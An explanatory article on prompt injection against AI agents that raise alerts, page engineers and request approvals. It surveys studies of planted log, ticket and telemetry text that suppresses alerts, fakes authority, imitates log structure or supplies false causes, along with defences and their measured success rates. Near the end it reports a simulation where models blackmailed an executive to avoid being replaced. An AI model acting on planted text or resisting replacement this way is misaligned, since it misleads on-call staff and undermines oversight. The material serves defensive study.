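# Prompt injection against the alerts and approval requests of AI agents, and enforcement outside the model

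## How an AI agent warns people, and how planted text can interfere

An AI agent is a language model that reads data and acts through tools such as a shell, an e-mail account or a paging service. Companies use agents to monitor computer systems and alert people when something goes wrong. These agents also ask permission before taking a risky step. An agent writes these alerts and requests using logs, support tickets, web pages and e-mails, and outsiders can write some of that material. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, and the model follows them. Planted text can stop a warning from going out, send it to the wrong person, set off false alarms, or make a dangerous action look harmless to the person who has to approve it.

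### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It cannot open a log or ring a phone by itself. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does those things. The harness gives the model a system prompt, in which the operator describes the agent's purpose and how it should behave, and a list of tools with the arguments each one takes. If the model's output contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and returns it all to the model, which produces the next step. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an agent that customers assemble themselves by writing a system prompt, selecting tools and attaching "skills" that hold knowledge about their own systems. The agent runs on demand or on a schedule.

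Agents that look after live systems are recent products. The AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates failures in running applications, became generally available on 31 March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *AWS pushes to automate application monitoring and penetration testing with AI agents*, 2026). PagerDuty, whose software calls engineers when a service fails, sells a similar agent. Russo (2026), in *New enhancements to PagerDuty's SRE Agent*, describes its intended use. A high-severity alert starts the agent, which pulls logs and finds a slow database query. It then posts a summary that links a 15% rise in checkout errors to a recent database migration, and suggests a fix. The engineer presses the button "after a quick gut check". This is a vendor's illustration, not a real incident, but it shows how much of the engineer's picture of the failure can come from a summary that the model wrote.

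PagerDuty has also given its agent a larger part in deciding whom to page. PagerDuty says that when an AI feature fails, the agent's jobs include classifying whether the incident needs a human at all. Since 31 July 2026, the company has let some customers put the agent on call as a "virtual responder" (*SRE Agent on Escalation Policies now available for Early Access*, 2026).

### An on-call agent for a payment service

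Suppose a company runs a payment service and leaves an agent on call overnight. The agent reads the application's logs and the tickets that customers write. It can call one tool, page(recipient, severity, message), which sends an urgent notification to the recipient's phone. In an ordinary incident, a faulty release makes card payments fail, errors fill the log, and several customers complain of double charges. The agent connects the errors to the complaints and pages the payments engineer at high severity with a short account of the problem.

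Commercial tools let an agent do more than this. PagerDuty's *Introduction to MCP Tools* lists 68 tools that an AI assistant can call over the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to software. One tool creates an incident, another adds responders to it, and a third, manage_incidents, changes its status, urgency, assignment or escalation level. An agent with all of these tools can therefore quiet an alert as well as raise one.

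The attacker in the example is a customer who can only write a ticket and cause an entry to appear in the log. He has no password to the company's systems and cannot edit the agent's system prompt, its tools or existing log entries. He may have found a flaw in the refund process and want nobody to look at it before morning.

Adding text to a log takes no skill. Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack* that applications typically record an error together with the input that triggered it, so any regular user whose input causes an error can add their own text to the log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) makes the same observation about request parameters and the user-agent string, which identifies a browser to a server. The client supplies both, and an accurate log should store them unchanged, so it passes an attacker's text to whatever reads it next. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*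 (2026) describes an experiment in which crafted requests left misleading telemetry (the logs and measurements that a running system emits), and operations agents that acted on it compromised their own clusters. Cleaning the telemetry before the agents read it blocked those particular attacks.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) assumes nearly the same attacker, someone remote and without credentials who knows that the defender uses a language model somewhere downstream but does not know its exact prompt. The model in that study has no tools and only labels events, writes summaries and recommends responses. Harm is still possible, because a malicious event labeled harmless, or a summary that omits the attack, can delay the people who would have contained it.

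AWS advises users of its DevOps Agent to let only trusted users access the systems that feed the agent, including those that produce logs and tickets. The payment company in this example cannot do that, because its ticket system exists for the public to write in. AWS also gives the agent tools that cannot change any resource, except by opening tickets and support cases. That limit protects the infrastructure well, but the exception still lets the agent write to people, which is the capability an attacker needs to mislead the engineer on call.

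### One stream of tokens

The customer's ticket can act as an instruction because, before each step, the harness joins it with the system prompt and the log lines into a single sequence of tokens. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the usual way to do this, with a template that mixes the developer's text with values filled in at run time. The boundary between them is also text, so the model has to infer which parts carry authority.

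Model providers wrap each part of the text a model reads in role tags that distinguish the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools. They train the model to rank these roles, so that it may use a tool's output as information but should never follow instructions in it. A ticket would arrive under the tool tag. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether that ranking holds inside the model. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise the tag around a passage. Every training passage appeared under every tag, so the probes could not rely on style or subject.

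The researchers then ran the probes over a short conversation about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b. With correct tags, the probes gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With all tags removed, the figure was 83%. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the probes still gave the reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and only a 2% probability of being user text, so style outweighed the label. One conversation is weak evidence, and a probe measures something correlated with the model's behaviour rather than the behaviour itself, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern for other roles and models. On their account, a ticket written in the style of an operations manager could carry some of a manager's authority despite its tag.

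Whether better training could close the gap completely is disputed. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that it cannot. Shared-embedding models turn every token, whoever wrote it, into a vector in the same space, and the paper argues that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible as long as nothing enforces a separation between instructions and data. Even if the proof holds, it rules out only perfect prevention. It doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, and it leaves room for something outside the model to enforce the separation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the more practical point that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but create no hard security boundary.

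### The comparison with databases

Databases once had a problem that looks much the same. Programs query them in SQL, a formal command language. If a program builds a command by pasting a customer's input into it, the customer can supply a piece of command, and the database will run it. Security engineers call this SQL injection, and they have a dependable cure, the prepared statement (or parameterised query). The program first sends the command with a gap in it, for example:

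`SELECT status FROM tickets WHERE customer = ?`

The database parses this and fixes its structure before the program supplies the customer's text to fill the gap. Whatever that text contains, the database treats it as a value to compare with other values and never parses it as a command.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares SQL injection with two older confusions of data with control, buffer overflows (where an attacker's data overwrites a program's control state) and cross-site scripting (where it runs as code in a web page). All three have structural remedies, but the paper's table leaves the entry for prompt injection open. Prepared statements, the remedy for SQL injection, work because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value, and English has no such grammar. In *Prompt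 injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C called the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect a cure. He argued that a language model only ever predicts the next token, and he prefers to call it an "inherently confusable deputy". In the classic "confused deputy" flaw, an outsider tricks a program into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair such a program, but David C doubts that anyone can fully repair a model.

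A prepared statement protects a database by preventing the customer's text from influencing what a command does, but the on-call agent has to let tickets influence it, because a customer's complaint may be the earliest sign that payments are failing. A harmful ticket also doesn't need to contain an instruction. It can give a false explanation for the errors in the log, and even a perfect separation of instructions from data would let that through, just as a prepared statement will store a false address. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the most effective real attacks as increasingly similar to social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. Detecting these attacks then becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

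### What the alerting channel has to deliver

The alerting channel is the whole path from the evidence to the person warned: the data source, the decision to warn, the message and its delivery. The payment service's channel should have four properties.

1. An alert that people need arrives, and in time to be of use. It fails here if the agent never calls page(), or picks a severity too low to make the phone ring.
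2. It reaches the right person, which depends on the recipient argument.
3. It describes the facts. The message has to be true, and the severity has to match what has happened.
4. Alerts are few enough for people to read. No single call decides this, since it depends on everything else that the agent has sent that night.

Engineers had similar standards for alerts before AI agents. O'Reilly's *Reduce toil through better alerting* judges an alert by whether it came on time, reached the right person, had relevant content and prompted any action beyond an acknowledgement. These standards can conflict. An agent that pages an engineer at every doubt will rarely miss a real failure, but the engineer may stop reading its alerts after a week.

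The channel carries alerts, escalations and approval requests. An alert tells a person that something in a monitored system needs attention. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines it as a notification for a human to read, and calls it a ticket, an e-mail alert or a page depending on where it is sent. An escalation is an agent's decision to hand a matter to a human, together with the message that does so. For example, the on-call agent might escalate a run of odd refunds because it cannot tell fraud from a sales promotion. An approval request asks a person or an automated approver to permit a specific action, such as restarting the payment database, before it runs.

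If an attacker suppresses an alert or an escalation, the engineer has no reason to suspect that a message is missing. Suppressing an approval request does less damage, provided that software holds the action until the engineer answers. The danger with approval requests is that the engineer approves one that describes the action wrongly.

A product can require approval for some actions but leave warnings to the model. Microsoft's *Run modes*, a guide to its Azure SRE Agent, describes a review mode in which the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to press Approve or Deny. The buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent sends e-mails and posts to Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat, without this approval, based on its own reasoning and the customer's written response plan, unless the customer adds further controls.

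### Rules in the prompt and enforcement outside the model

Suppose an operator wants pages about payments to go only to people on tonight's payments rota. The operator can write that requirement into the system prompt. This makes it a prompt-level rule, which holds only if the model follows it, and the customer's ticket enters the same stream of tokens later. Alternatively, the operator can have the code behind page() check the recipient against the rota and refuse to page anyone else. This is system-level enforcement, where code or permissions outside the model impose the requirement whatever the model outputs. It relies on trusted code, meaning ordinary software that the agent can neither alter nor instruct. The allow, ask and deny rules for individual tools in Microsoft's *Run modes* are a commercial example.

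The on-call schedule needs protection too. PagerDuty lists a tool that overrides the schedule, and an agent with this tool could add a new person to the schedule and then page them without breaking the rule.

Several recent works favour relying mainly on enforcement outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and check every consequential action at the boundary where it takes effect. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, want authority over instructions held outside the model for the same reason. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. His employer gives him rules but expects some customers to mislead him anyway, so it uses software to cap the refund amount.

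It is harder to decide how strict enforcement should be for an alerting tool than for a refund. David C repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's information should have only that party's privileges. A customer cannot page the payments engineer, so if the rule were taken literally, the agent would lose access to page() as soon as it opened a customer's ticket, and the company would have no on-call agent. A workable limit has to be narrower, restricting whom the agent may page, how often and in what form.

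Even a good limit of this sort protects only part of the channel. The rota check secures the second property but not the third, because a page to the right engineer can still contain a false account. It does not secure the first either, because an agent that stays silent after reading a planted ticket never calls page(), so the check never runs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* aims to prevent prohibited actions and flows of information, and staying silent involves neither. Guarding against silence requires a different mechanism, such as an ordinary threshold alarm that pages the engineer whether or not the agent does.

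## Attacker-written evidence that hides or downgrades an alert

An attacker can suppress or delay an alert by planting a log entry that the on-call agent will read. The attack succeeds if the model concludes from the entry that nothing serious has happened, or that the matter can wait until morning. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the page() tool or the rota.

### How a request reaches the model

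A server fills in some fields of a log entry itself, such as the time, and copies others from the request. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects the entries from many machines in one place. When the agent investigates, its harness queries the SIEM and puts recent entries into the model's context. The model may then label each event as benign or malicious, summarise the incident for an engineer, or recommend a response.

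An attacker can get text into a security log with almost no effort by sending a suspicious request, because the log exists to record such requests. He doesn't have to wait for an agent to visit, as he would if he hid instructions in a web page. Rohan Pandey and Archit Bhujang point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a single request can carry both the attempted break-in and the text meant to excuse it. The defender can't ignore entries from strangers, because the hostile ones are those he most needs to read. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, call this kind of input "hostile by construction".

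Some malware now contains text meant to mislead AI analysis tools. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program that steals data and contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, exhausted memory and full disks. SentinelLABS links the program with high confidence to activity aligned with North Korea. The messages imitate the text that an AI triage tool wraps around the files it examines, and they seem designed to make the model abandon its analysis, cut it short or refuse it. They enter the model's context much as text planted in a log would, although they are inside a program. SentinelLABS reports no test against a working triage tool, so the success rate is unknown. Operators can still guard against this attack by treating an unfinished analysis as a reason to alert someone, never as a clean result.

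### Labels, summaries and recommendations

Pandey and Bhujang tested all three kinds of output. For each task they generated 200 synthetic log entries, 120 malicious and 80 benign, in the format of two public intrusion-detection datasets. The malicious entries included SQL injection, logins with stolen passwords, and data smuggled out through domain-name lookups. They then added a short text to each malicious entry, in a randomly chosen field that an outsider could write to. They tested only one model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which was already old by 2026.

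The planted texts came from four families:

- Crude overrides tell the model to disregard its instructions.
- False claims of authority pose as a note from someone on the security team.
- Imitations of structure copy the formatting of the log or of a finished verdict, so that the model may mistake the attacker's words for part of the system around the log.
- Disguised texts make an instruction look like encoded data.

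The researchers ran every family without a defence and then with three common ones. Structured prompting wraps each field in tags and tells the model that field values are untrusted data. Sanitising adds a filter that replaces suspicious keywords before the model reads the entry. Constrained output keeps the tags but not the filter, and restricts the answer to a fixed form, such as a label from a short list or one of a few pre-written sentences. With the undefended version as a fourth mode, there were 48 conditions.

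For labels, the researchers measured the suppression rate, the share of malicious events that the model called benign. A recommendation counted as a successful attack if it advised no action or discouraged escalation. A summary counted if it accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack, or reached a benign verdict that the log contradicted. The table gives the success rates in *Poisoning the Watchtower* for three of the families; the disguised texts never succeeded.

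| Attack and task | No defence | Structured prompting | Sanitising | Constrained output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crude override: labels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Crude override: summaries | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Crude override: recommendations | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| False authority: labels | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority: summaries | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority: recommendations | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
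| Imitated structure: labels | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitated structure: summaries | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Imitated structure: recommendations | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The main rates have a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the difference between 15% and 22% may be due to chance. The fall from 68% to 15% is too large to be explained that way.

Crude overrides failed completely against labels, which is consistent with developers having trained models against them for years. But Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, which they calibrated to earlier published results, predicted that crude overrides would succeed 92% of the time without a defence. A company that tests its agent only with crude commands could conclude that the agent is safe, even though a false claim of authority could succeed on two alerts in three.

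When the task was labeling, constrained output did worse against those claims than structured prompting (33% compared with 15%), even though it includes the same tags and warning. The added restriction applies only to the answer, and the model has already read the false claim by then. A fixed format makes the answer easier for code to check but doesn't improve the judgement behind it. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a narrower choice of answers tips more doubtful cases towards benign. They describe the choice as binary, but their methods description gives an example with three labels, so I would treat the explanation as tentative.

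Across all families and tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with constrained output. That average understates the remaining risk, because two of the four families rarely worked even without a defence, and an attacker who knows this won't use them. For the other two, false authority and imitated structure, the average fell from about 51% to 24%. The defences still halve the risk, but a one-in-four chance of success is enough for an attacker who can send many requests for free.

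The experiment has no control in which the model reads the same malicious entries without planted text, so some of the failures could in principle be ordinary mistakes. The disguised texts offer a rough substitute. They scored 0% in all twelve of their conditions, which suggests that gpt-4o-mini rarely missed these attacks on its own, although strange text in a field may itself make an entry look more suspicious. The published rates also cover only the malicious entries, so they don't show whether a defence made the model raise more false alarms about the benign ones.

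### What a summary can leave out

Attacks that imitated structure succeeded against 96% of undefended summaries. In these cases, the model left out the intrusion, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act, but none of the summaries was counted as explicitly labeling it benign.

An omission is harder to notice in a summary than in a set of labels. If the payment company's agent has to label 200 events, ordinary code can count the labels and find any that are missing. Counting doesn't work for a summary, because a summary is meant to leave most events out. Suppose three of last night's log entries show somebody probing the refund form. A summary could accurately report the volume of traffic, a brief rise in errors and the service's recovery, but omit those three entries. The engineer who reads it would think the night was uneventful. A program that searches the agent's output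 for events marked benign would find none and pass the summary too. Pandey and Bhujang warn that such a program would miss nearly all the successful attacks on summaries.

The 96% figure combines omissions, softened descriptions and benign conclusions. The paper doesn't report them separately or explain how its scoring recognised an omission. Its one printed example of a successful attack is a summary stating that the entry "has been classified as benign", yet the results record no benign labels for imitated structure in any summary condition. Presumably the scoring looked for a label in a particular format and ignored the same word in a sentence. If so, a label check can miss a benign verdict stated outright in the summary.

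A more careful operator might have a second model check the summary against the log. This kind of check usually tests whether the source supports each statement in the summary, so a truthful but incomplete summary will pass. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) explain in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information "leaves no output span to inspect". *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes a prompt that its authors used in production to have a model check clinical notes. The prompt even told the model not to flag information that the note had left out.

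Asking a model directly what is missing may not help much either. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models were poor at detecting information removed from a document, and they did worse when there were fewer omissions. That favors an attacker, who usually wants only one. Newer models may do better, but omissions are still common when nobody is attacking. *OmitEHR* (2026) reports that omission is now the most frequent failure found in evaluations of AI-written summaries of medical records. Clinicians reviewed the omissions that the paper's detector found in summaries of 25 hospital admissions, and confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful ones per summary. These rates may not transfer to security logs, but they do suggest that an engineer who discovers an omission will have trouble telling sabotage from an ordinary mistake.

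*AbsenceBench* found that models noticed missing content much more often when a placeholder marked where it had been. An alerting system could use the same idea by having trusted code list every event that a conventional detection rule has flagged, with a space beside each for the model's account. If the model omitted an event, the space beside it would be empty. This helps only with events that the rules catch, and the model could still fill the space with a false explanation.

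Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the specific fields behind any benign judgement, and that its output remain advisory for severe detections. Citations make an answer easier to check, but a genuine citation can still be irrelevant. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), two models sorting security alerts cited only events that were in the evidence, but on real attacks, only 56% of the events cited by one model and 68% of those cited by the other belonged to the attack. Information about a citation's source must also come from somewhere the attacker can't write to. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which one planted line of false source information defeated a simple check on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to have the harness tie each piece of returned data to the tool call that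 produced it and ignore any claims in the data about its own origin.

### Misleading telemetry and operations agents

The model in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment could only write answers. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on AIOps agents, which investigate failures on running systems and propose repairs. The attacker knows nothing about the agent's internal design and, like the customer in the payment example, can only send material that the application may record.

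The attacker's text offers a plausible but false cause for the errors under investigation, along with a harmful repair. It doesn't order the agent to do anything outside its job. Since the attacker caused the errors, he can choose an explanation that fits them. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking, because the planted explanation gives the agent a quick way to finish its assigned task. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) lists compromised operational evidence as a threat alongside attacks carried by prompts, and this attack has features of both.

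The researchers tested three demonstration applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking service) with two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to make the agent propose one of three harmful repairs: adding an untrusted source of software, returning to a version with a known flaw, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each combination five times, for a total of 180 trials. An attack succeeded if the agent's proposed repair matched the one the attacker wanted. Another model, o4-mini, compared the two, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

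About 90% of the attacks succeeded. GPT-4.1 resisted more often than GPT-4o, but attacks on it still succeeded 84% of the time. The success rate was lowest against the hotel service, at 82%, because outsiders could influence only the web addresses in its records, and the standard encoding of those addresses garbled the attacker's text. In most trials, a conventional alarm had started the agent's investigation. In 15 other trials, the agent inspected the system without an alarm, and the attacker succeeded in 11.

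Ordinary injection phrases failed here too. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten of them on the combination most favourable to the attacker, and none produced the harmful repair. In 53.6% of these runs, the agent recognised the telemetry as the work of a bot or attacker and suggested countermeasures. In most of the others, it ignored the planted text and diagnosed something else.

The study scored repairs rather than warnings, but this comparison still matters for alerts. The agent could report that someone was attacking the application, but when the planted text gave it a credible technical explanation, it usually reported a software fault. An engineer who receives that report still gets a timely alert about real errors, but in a downgraded form that leads him to check a version number while an intruder is at work. Part of the contrast may arise because the ordinary phrases give the attacker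 away, so the figures can't show how many correct warnings the false explanation displaced.

The agents also made the false reports more convincing. In one case the attacker's text blamed an outdated web server, and the agent looked up the exact version running on the system and added it to the diagnosis, so an engineer who checked that detail would find it correct. Pasquini and colleagues worry that such details help a bad repair get past a human reviewer, but they didn't test this with people. Automatic detectors running beside the agent offered little protection, and two of the three missed every planted text.

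### Removing the attacker's words before the model reads them

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defensive program, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text from the telemetry without trying to decide whether it is malicious. It relies on applications writing most of their log entries from fixed templates, where outside input appears only in certain places.

Before the agent goes into service, the program finds those places by sending a harmless marker through the application's public entry points and searching the resulting logs, measurements and request traces for it. An outsider can write to any field that contains the marker. For loosely structured entries, a language model drafts a pattern that separates this field from the rest, and code tests the pattern on several samples. No outsider has contributed any text at this stage, so an attacker can't influence the patterns.

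While the agent is running, AIOpsShield intercepts telemetry before it reaches the model, compares it with the patterns, and replaces each untrusted value with a neutral name. If an attacker put a message in a username and the login failed, the agent would see a failed login by "User#12". The same value always gets the same name, so the agent can still see that one account caused fifty failures. Human operators keep access to the original log. Code outside the model makes the replacements, so this is an example of system-level enforcement.

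The researchers prepared 84 patterns for the social network, 12 for the hotel service and 132 for the shop, then repeated their attacks, none of which succeeded. To see whether the agent could still do its work, they also ran it three times on each of 12 troubleshooting tasks without an attacker. It completed 18 of 36 runs with the original telemetry and 17 with the cleaned version.

Losing only one run in 36 is reassuring, but the test did not challenge the defence much. On five of the 12 tasks, the agent failed every run with or without cleaned telemetry, so cleaning could not have made those results worse. The tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a badly configured network port and a missing database user, and an engineer can diagnose both without reading anything a customer wrote.

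Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can miss an entry point that the preparation did not cover, or an entry too irregular for a pattern to capture. It also does nothing about text that arrives by another route, such as a compromised tool. They argue that a defender, who can read the application's source code, should find the entry points more easily than an attacker. That seems right for a stable application, but a company that releases new code every week would have to keep repeating the preparation. The test of the defence also reused the original attacks, and no attacker searched specifically for fields that the patterns had missed.

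Replacing an outsider's words with a neutral name causes a larger problem when those words are the evidence. The payment company's agent relies on customers' complaints, and it can learn only that someone wrote in from a ticket reduced to "Message#7". Similarly, in a security log of an attempted SQL injection, the proof of the attack is in the text that the attacker submitted. If a program replaces that text, the model can no longer see the attack, and the defence itself has suppressed the alert. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to carry over to AI-run security centres. Their sanitiser would carry over less easily, because it suits agents that diagnose faults from structured telemetry. A security team would at least need conventional detection rules that run on the original text and pass their findings to the model.

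### Results on newer models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of either study on a 2026 model. The exact percentages therefore describe gpt-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and a current model could do considerably better. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compared how well models sort true alerts from false ones without an attacker. Advanced models such as GPT-5 consistently did better than less capable ones such as gpt-4o-mini, the model that Pandey and Bhujang used. But being good at triage doesn't necessarily make a model resistant to planted text, and Shah found that the rate at which eight models ran commands planted in logs ranged from 0% to 86.2%.

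*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* is the closest thing to a newer test. It compares verdicts on every case with and without instruction-like text planted in fields such as the titles of code changes and employees' reasons for emergency access, a control that Pandey and Bhujang lacked. With text in half the writable fields, a lightweight model called flash-lite encountered it in 13 cases and Google's Gemini 4 in seven. Neither closed a case because of it. When the researchers filled all the writable fields in the events belonging to the attack, the planted text led flash-lite to close one case, but also to keep three open that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 again closed none, and raised the affected cases to malicious.

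On this evidence, clumsy planted text can backfire by drawing attention to the event it was meant to hide. The samples are too small to support much more. If a model closes none of seven cases, its true failure rate could be as high as 35% at the 95% confidence level, and for 13 cases the limit is about 21%. The planted strings were also fixed and resembled commands. The study calls them a weak test, and strings of that kind had already failed against older models. The attacks that worked in 2026's two main studies imitated trusted sources or gave a believable explanation. How often such attacks would succeed against a current model has not been measured.

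## False, misdirected and excessive escalations

An agent that sends a warning can still mislead the person who receives it. At the payment company, the agent chooses the three arguments of page() and decides when and how often to call it. A planted ticket could therefore change five parts of an escalation: its trigger, recipient, severity, content and volume.

In the table, "demonstrated" means that researchers have made a model produce this kind of output, and "inferred" means that attacks on other tools make it reasonable to guess that the failure can happen.

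| Part | What a planted ticket could cause | Property that fails | What the company would notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A page about a failure that never happened | The message is true | An engineer gets up and finds nothing wrong | Inferred |
| Recipient | A page to someone off duty or outside the company | The alert reaches the right person | Nothing, until the recipient asks about it | Inferred |
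| Severity | A real attack marked as minor, or a trifle marked as urgent | The severity matches the facts; if it is too low, the alert is also late | A message waiting in the morning, or a needless call at 3 a.m. | Understating demonstrated; overstating inferred |
| Content | A false cause, or an innocent address named as the attacker's | The message is true | A plausible report with details that check out | False causes demonstrated; invented addresses inferred |
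| Volume | Dozens of pages in one night | Alerts are few enough to read | A phone that keeps ringing | Inferred |

The demonstrated entries are based on *Poisoning the Watchtower* and the tests by Pasquini and colleagues, in which planted text led models to play down attacks or blame software faults. Neither study connected the model to a pager, so neither tested whether these mistakes would appear in a page. They probably would, since the model would write the page from the same context.

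The company would have the most trouble noticing that an escalation went to the wrong person. If the agent pages a database engineer who is on holiday instead of the payments engineer who is needed, the records still show that a page went out and a phone rang, and a monitor that counts the agent's pages shows a normal number for the night.

A false alarm can also hide a real attack. The customer who wants nobody to look at the refund process could try to get the agent to report a failing database. The engineer would then investigate the database instead of the refund process.

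### An extra call that leaves the task intact

*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that planted text can make an agent send something nobody asked for, though with a different kind of tool. It studied agents connected to an attacker's server, which offered tools over the Model Context Protocol. The attacker put an instruction in one of the tool descriptions that the model reads. The agent did the user's job as usual, then made one more call, which sent the user's request, the other service's response and the agent's own reply to a logging tool that the attacker controlled.

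The researchers tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model gpt-oss-120b) on 555 tasks across five servers, including GitHub's and PayPal's. In two of the 20 combinations of model and server, GPT-5 never made a valid call to the server it needed, so those results don't measure resistance. In the other 18, the agent made the extra call in 63% to 100% of runs. When it did, 77% to 96% of the copied fields were accurate. The researchers also saw the extra call in two commercial products, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but tested only one configuration of each.

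The agents usually finished their real work anyway. In 16 of the 18 combinations, the share of tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points, so a user who saw only the agent's answer would rarely have noticed a problem. Both exceptions involved GPT-5, whose completion rate fell by 21.5 points on the GitHub tasks and 18.4 on those for Mapbox, a mapping service.

Defences made little difference. On GitHub tasks with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 63% of the time without a defence and 55% of the time when a second model screened the tool descriptions. It succeeded 60% of the time with prompt sandwiching, which repeats the real task after the untrusted text, and also with IPIGuard, which tracks the dependencies between tool calls. One of two detectors missed all 100 poisoned descriptions. The other caught 91 of them but also flagged 136 of 159 harmless ones, because harmless descriptions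 also contain instructions on when and how to use a tool. A detector for support tickets could have similar trouble, since customers write things like "please call me back today".

In the payment example, the customer controls only a ticket, while the attacker in *Log-To-Leak* ran a server that the company had chosen to connect, and a model may well trust a tool's description more than a stranger's complaint. The extra call in *Log-To-Leak* also went to the attacker's own tool, whereas page() belongs to the company, but this difference matters less because the harness will run either call if nothing checks it. Hu and colleagues list as a precondition that the agent can call the logging tool without separate authorisation, and an on-call agent must be able to call page() in the same way to reach anyone in time. However, a false page is easier to discover than a leak because it alerts someone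 directly.

So the experiment makes it plausible that an attack could cause a false page, but it doesn't show how often one would succeed. It is weaker evidence about floods of pages, since the attack aimed for only one extra call per task. Hu and colleagues suggest requiring separate authorisation for calls that a task doesn't need, but they didn't test this.

### Invented evidence in a trusted report

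A false page can do more damage if it contains something the engineer can act on. Security analysts search for or block indicators of compromise, such as network addresses, account names and file names that point to an intruder. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* warns that an attacker could invent such indicators and have an AI agent deliver them to an analyst.

The system in that paper watches a decoy, a storage area on AWS filled with fake files that no employee has reason to open. When someone accesses it, an agent gathers the records of that session and writes a report. The designers required every factual claim in the report to follow from something the agent had observed, and they gave the model only that evidence. In ten staged intrusions, they found no claim that broke this rule.

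This rule protects against a model that makes things up, but an attacker who can write to the decoy can get around it by putting an address in a file name, which the agent then observes. A report that presents the address as the intruder's own may claim more than the evidence supports, but an analyst who checks the log will find the address there. The paper warns that people could trust such false indicators because the system's other reports are well grounded.

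Suppose the payment company's customer writes that the strange refunds all come from a certain address, which actually belongs to the company's card processor. The agent includes the address in its page, a tired engineer blocks it, and card payments stop. The customer has caused an outage without access to any of the company's systems. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* expects the consequences to be worse if software acts on the agent's findings, for example by revoking keys or blocking addresses, before any analyst has read the report.

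The paper presents this as a risk but does not demonstrate it. None of the ten test scenarios included planted instructions, and the people who built the system also scored it. The prototype already groups events using only fields that AWS fills in, so an attacker's text can't change which events his activity is grouped with. The designers have specified but not built other protections, such as shortening the fields that outsiders write and marking them as data.

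They also propose a test that would separately measure whether a planted string appears in the report, whether the model acts on it, and whether it sets off an unintended tool call. The string should appear in the report because it is evidence of the attack.

### Why agents have escalation routes

A company could avoid these problems by building an agent that can't contact anyone, but that agent would have to guess or drop the matter when it couldn't tell fraud from a sales promotion. Being able to contact a human may also keep an agent from doing something harmful on its own.

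The evidence for that second benefit comes from a blackmail simulation. Anthropic had 16 models from several developers oversee the e-mail of a fictional company, with permission to send messages without human approval. Each model learned from the e-mails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that day. Many of the models threatened to expose him. In a version where the company's plans also conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs.

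Wiser Human reused the scenario with ten models in a study reported in Gomez's paper *Adapting Insider Risk mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*. Employers often provide escalation routes and grievance channels so that trusted staff under pressure have a constructive alternative to misusing their access. Wiser Human offered the models similar routes, along with reminders about compliance. The most effective measure reduced the average blackmail rate across all the models from 38.7% to 0.85%, without any retraining.

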